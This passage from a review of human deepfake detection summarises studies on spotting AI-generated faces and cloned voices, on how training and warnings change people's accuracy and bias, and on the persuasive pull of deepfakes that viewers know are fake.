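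The players may also have differed. They were anonymous volunteers, and nobody knows how many played both games. They had less practice in 2026, averaging about 20 clips each, compared with 32 in 2021. Practice appears to improve accuracy, which in the new game was 67.0% over a player's first five clips and 71.0% among those who had played more than 15, with no further gain after about 20. Some of that increase may come from weaker players quitting early, but less practice could still explain part of the overall decline.

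Lavan and colleagues found that listeners' judgments of real voices depended on which AI voices they heard alongside them. Three groups judged the same 40 real recordings. The group that also heard generic AI voices judged the recordings to be human 81% of the time, compared with 62% for the group that heard voice clones and 72% for the group that heard both. The researchers collected all the answers within a week in October 2024, so a long-term loss of trust cannot explain the differences. They suggest that convincing fakes make listeners second-guess their judgments of real voices.

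That 19-point gap is more than twice the 8.6-point fall in Müller and Choong's game, where players also had more convincing fakes, made by newer generators, to compare with real speech. Suspicion can also grow during a test. Groh and colleagues found that their paid participants became 0.9% more likely to call a video fake with each one they saw. The two games cannot show that better fakes have made people doubt real speech outside experiments, though this may well happen. Playing the original 2021 clips to new listeners would be a more direct test.

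### From faces to voices

Earlier research had linked skill at recognizing faces with skill at recognizing voices, so people who are good at spotting synthetic faces might also be good at spotting cloned voices. To check this, Ivory and colleagues gave the 172 people who had judged Firefly faces a second test, with 20 real voices and 20 clones from Lavan and colleagues' collection. Participants could play each clip only once. They classified 54.0% of the clips correctly, with a d′ of 0.20, compared with 0.85 for faces.

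People who did well on faces did only slightly better than others on voices. Face scores accounted for about 2% of the variation in voice scores, and the link narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .053). The researchers calculated that they would have needed 387 people to confirm a link that weak. The two tasks may still draw on a shared skill, but the result gives little reason to expect a large overlap.

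The voice test was also poorly suited to finding a link with face detection. It used only 20 real and 20 cloned voices, so chance alone would give listeners' d′ scores a standard deviation of about 0.4, and the actual figure was 0.45. Much of the difference between listeners may therefore have been chance, which would hide a stronger link. Longer tests, or clones that at least some listeners can reliably detect, would give a clearer answer.

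Participants' confidence carried over between faces and voices much more strongly than their skill did. Confidence in one accounted for 66% of the variation in confidence in the other. For voices, though, confidence was almost no guide to accuracy, averaging 3.83 out of 5 for correct answers and 3.74 for wrong ones.

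## Whether training and warnings help

Training can make people better at telling fakes from real items, which raises d′. It can also just make them more likely to call anything fake, so they catch more fakes but reject more real items. A warning can have either effect, and it can also change how much people believe a video, whether or not they recognize it as fake.

### More skill or more suspicion

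Nightingale and Farid's trained participants did better than their untrained ones, but the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two groups at random. Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg designed *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* to avoid this problem. They randomly divided 280 people into an untrained group and three groups that got help detecting StyleGAN2 faces. One group saw labelled examples, another read advice about rendering artefacts, and the third got the same advice with reminders during the test. None of the three did significantly better than the untrained group.

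Later papers report different scores for this study. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 59.7% to 64.3%, while Gray and colleagues give about 60% for the groups that got help and 51% for the untrained group. The narrower range fits the null result better, since a nine-point gap would probably have been significant with about 70 people per group. Mai and colleagues report that the help led people to catch more fakes but also to call more real photographs fake.

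*AI Synthesised Faces* (McGuire, Nightingale and Taylor, 2025) reports preliminary results for a mixture of GAN and diffusion faces. People who took a tutorial on visual flaws got 62% right, compared with 55% in a control group. But the ability to tell real faces from fake ones did not differ significantly (d′ was 0.34 with training and 0.26 without). Response bias changed much more, from none (c = 0.01) to a strong lean toward answering "fake" (c = −0.56).

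These scores imply that the trained group caught about 77% of the fakes, against 55% in the control group, but also called about 65% of the real faces fake, against 44%. Accuracy rose because the test seems to have contained about two fakes for every real face, a ratio inferred from the published accuracy of 62%. With equal numbers of real and fake faces, both groups would have scored about 55%.

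Such training could do harm where fakes are rare. If 1 face in 100 were fake, only about 1.2% of the faces that either group called fake would actually be fake, and the trained group would mislabel far more real faces. This assumes that people judge faces the same way when fakes are rare. Josephs and colleagues' results cast doubt on that assumption, but *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of fakes did not significantly affect how well people told real speeches from fabricated ones.

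*Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (2025) found a small gain from a short training session in a controlled experiment with 184 participants. Those who took the session improved by 3.69 percentage points and finished 2.79 points ahead of those who did not. The trained participants became better at recognizing synthetic faces but worse at recognizing real ones.

In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) found that brief tips helped people tell deepfake images from authentic ones without making them more sceptical of the authentic ones. They suggest this is because they gave one short lesson on a few especially revealing flaws. In an earlier study they discuss, repeated lessons on artefacts had pushed people toward answering "synthetic".

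### Five minutes of artefact training

Gray and colleagues trained people for about five minutes to spot faces made by StyleGAN3, a generator from 2021. Participants saw six synthetic faces with captions pointing out flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. They then judged ten faces, with feedback after each, and saw the flawed examples again. The test used 80 new StyleGAN3 faces and 80 photographs.

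| Group | People | Fakes caught | d′ | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary viewers, untrained | 61 | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary viewers, trained | 70 | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 63 | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 76 | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |

The trained groups had a higher d′, a measure of skill at telling real faces from fake ones. They also favoured neither answer, whereas the untrained groups tended to answer "real". A second experiment used pairs of faces, which rules out this kind of bias, and also found greater skill with training. Ordinary viewers picked the fake in 42% of pairs without training and 48% with it, while super-recognisers did so in 54% and 64%.

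Training raised ordinary viewers' d′ by 0.42, but only to chance, because AI hyperrealism had put them so far below it. The scores imply that untrained viewers called about 46% of the photographs fake, but only 31% of the synthetic faces. Trained viewers called about half of each fake. Knowing about artefacts seems to have only offset the misleading impression that the synthetic faces were real. Super-recognisers had no such deficit, so their gain of 0.71 took them well above chance. The two gains did not differ significantly, so training may have helped both groups about equally.

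Gray and colleagues recruited the trained and untrained participants separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Better face recognition cannot explain the super-recognisers' gain, because the trained super-recognisers scored slightly lower than the untrained ones on some face tests. Part of the gain may come from looking more carefully, since trained participants took nearly twice as long over each face, and among those who were not super-recognisers, slower ones tended to score higher.

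### Using the impression of the whole face

If people misinterpret the differences between real and AI-generated faces, learning to interpret them correctly might help more than looking for flaws such as odd teeth. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) trained 45 people to attend to six qualities of a face: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. They did not explicitly tell participants how to use these qualities. Synthetic faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive, according to Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science*.

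After training, everyone improved, average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best participants made almost no mistakes. Results from a separate group that took the test twice without training showed that practice could not explain the gains. MacLaurin reports in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* that a team at the University of Victoria in Canada then replicated the result with less than an hour of training.

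Accuracy can nearly double only if it starts at about 50% or lower, so part of this success depends on how badly untrained people do with StyleGAN faces. Dawel and colleagues have yet to show that the training works for other generators or that its benefits last, as ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* acknowledges. There is some reason to doubt that it works for other generators. Ivory and colleagues' participants rated Firefly faces as slightly more distinctive than photographs, and Sulimani and colleagues' participants remembered synthetic faces better than real ones, so someone who had learned that synthetic faces are bland and forgettable would misjudge those pictures.

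*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* (Seabrooke, Pattni and Highman, 2024) tested training that combined instructions about telltale features with practice on examples. Across four experiments with 661 people, untrained participants scored below chance on StyleGAN2 faces, while trained participants scored above chance. Two of the experiments included a test 20 days later, and trained participants still scored above chance.

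### Five generators, from StyleGAN2 to GPT-5

Guo and colleagues also tested whether training helps with images from newer generators. They examined 100 images from each of five generators, listed the visible flaws, and built two kinds of lesson. The general lesson had a five-minute video and ten practice questions covering all five generators. Each specific lesson had a shorter video and five questions about one generator. They randomly assigned 524 people to a generator and to either the general lesson or the specific one for that generator. Everyone judged ten single images and ten pairs before the lesson, and the same number of new ones afterwards.

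The table shows accuracy on single images. GRAM-HD is a GAN, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a diffusion model. The GPT-5 images came from the ChatGPT website.

| Generator | General lesson: before → after | Specific lesson: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
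| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

Before training, people did worst on the oldest generator, StyleGAN, and best on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the different flaws in the images. Pictures from Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 often have a polished, idealized look that people notice without training, whereas the flaws in StyleGAN faces are small and local.

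A careful forger could probably get more convincing faces out of these generators. Guo and colleagues describe using unretouched images. Kramer and colleagues edited their ChatGPT faces by hand, and their participants scored only 43%. The choice of images matters for GANs too. StyleGAN3 pictures often have mismatched glasses. Gray and colleagues left out faces with glasses, and their untrained viewers scored below chance on StyleGAN3, while Guo and colleagues' untrained participants scored 65% on the same generator.

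The general lesson raised accuracy by about three points on average across the five generators, but lowered it for Stable Diffusion. After the general lesson, participants caught more fakes from GPT-5 but also rejected more real photographs, so their accuracy hardly changed. Participants in the StyleGAN3 and Stable Diffusion groups also became worse at recognizing real photographs. The specific lessons raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points, with no significant loss of accuracy on real photographs.

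All participants received some training, so practice may account for part of these gains, as it seems to have in Müller and Choong's listening game. The second test also used different pictures, which may have been easier or harder than those in the first. Both problems affect the two lessons equally, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the gains themselves. The specific lesson's advantage was about 15 points for Stable Diffusion and 11 for GPT-5. For the three GANs, the gains from the two lessons did not differ significantly.

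Five months later, 342 of the participants repeated the second test without seeing the lesson again. Guo and colleagues compared scores for each generator, lesson and format, and found no significant decline in any of the 20 comparisons. The changes ranged from a loss of 7.3 points to a gain of 6.4, and scores on 20 new images were similar. But each comparison involved only about 34 people, too few to rule out a moderate decline. The participants who returned may also have been more interested than those who didn't.

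### Does the training survive a new generator?

The generator-specific lessons worked best, but someone who comes across a suspicious face online rarely knows which generator made it. Guo and colleagues did not train people on one generator and test them on another, but their list of flaws suggests that much of the benefit would disappear if they had. They found 13 kinds of flaw in StyleGAN2 images, and only two, hair that merges with the skin and oversimplified backgrounds, also appeared in GPT-5 images. Misshapen teeth, one of the flaws in Gray and colleagues' training, appeared in images from all three GANs but not in those from Stable Diffusion or GPT-5.

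Research on morphed passport photographs, which blend the faces of different people, also suggests that training people to spot artefacts helps only when the artefacts are obvious. Gray and colleagues describe one study in which training helped when people could look for blurred hair and jawlines. In another, researchers removed those flaws and taught people to look for subtler ones, such as overly smooth skin, and the training had no effect.

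General lessons can include new flaws as they appear, but they also encourage people to suspect many oddities, including some that occur in real photographs. Guo and colleagues' participants lost accuracy on Stable Diffusion in this way. The results cover generators up to 2025, and the flaws participants learned to look for may be less common in images from late 2026.

### Training on voices

Mai and colleagues randomly chose half of their 529 listeners to hear five labelled examples of synthetic speech before the test. The others listed possible uses of such speech and gave their opinion of it. The fakes came from VITS, a speech generator from 2021. Hearing the examples improved detection by less than 4%, according to the magazine Nautilus.

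*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used newer voice clones made with the open-source program GPT-SoVITS. Thirty Mandarin speakers listened to 297 recordings, two thirds of them cloned, and judged whether each speaker was human or AI. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The participants then heard about 12 minutes of stories labelled "human" or "AI", and judged another 297 recordings of new sentences.

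Listeners' judgments barely improved after training, but their brain responses to human and cloned speech now differed at delays of about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds. The recordings themselves differed in how their loudness rose and fell about 5 to 12 times a second, which listeners might learn to use. Yang and colleagues conclude that the auditory system adapts to such differences even when listeners cannot yet use them to answer correctly.

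That conclusion is tentative. The experiment had no untrained group, so listening to hundreds of clips may have changed the brain responses even without the labels. Two other methods of analysing the brain recordings showed little difference between human and cloned speech. During the training, participants only listened, without making judgments or getting feedback, so the result doesn't rule out benefits from more active practice.

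### Warnings

Warnings can be general, telling people that deepfakes exist or that they may be about to see one, or specific, identifying a particular video as fake. In an experiment by Köbis and colleagues, reading a general warning about the harms of deepfakes did not improve detection accuracy.

Lewis and colleagues also tested a general warning. After finding that unwarned viewers did not notice a deepfake of Tom Cruise, they told participants that at least one of five clips was fake. Only 21.6% picked out the deepfake and no other clip. The rest marked at least one genuine clip as fake. Choosing one clip at random would succeed 20% of the time, but this is only a rough benchmark because participants could choose more than one.

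*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two online experiments with political videos in which some participants received general information about deepfakes. The information did not help them spot manipulated videos, but it made them more likely to think that the videos they watched, including the real ones, were fake. The researchers point out that politicians could exploit such doubts to dismiss genuine footage.

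Results for faces are slightly more encouraging. The review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes an experiment with StyleGAN2 and older generators in which telling people to expect synthetic faces improved some of their classifications. Their eye movements depended more consistently on the warning and the stage of the task than on whether a face was real.

A specific warning removes the need to detect the fake, but people may still believe what they saw. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many who had been warned that the video was fake still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, even some who said they believed the warning.
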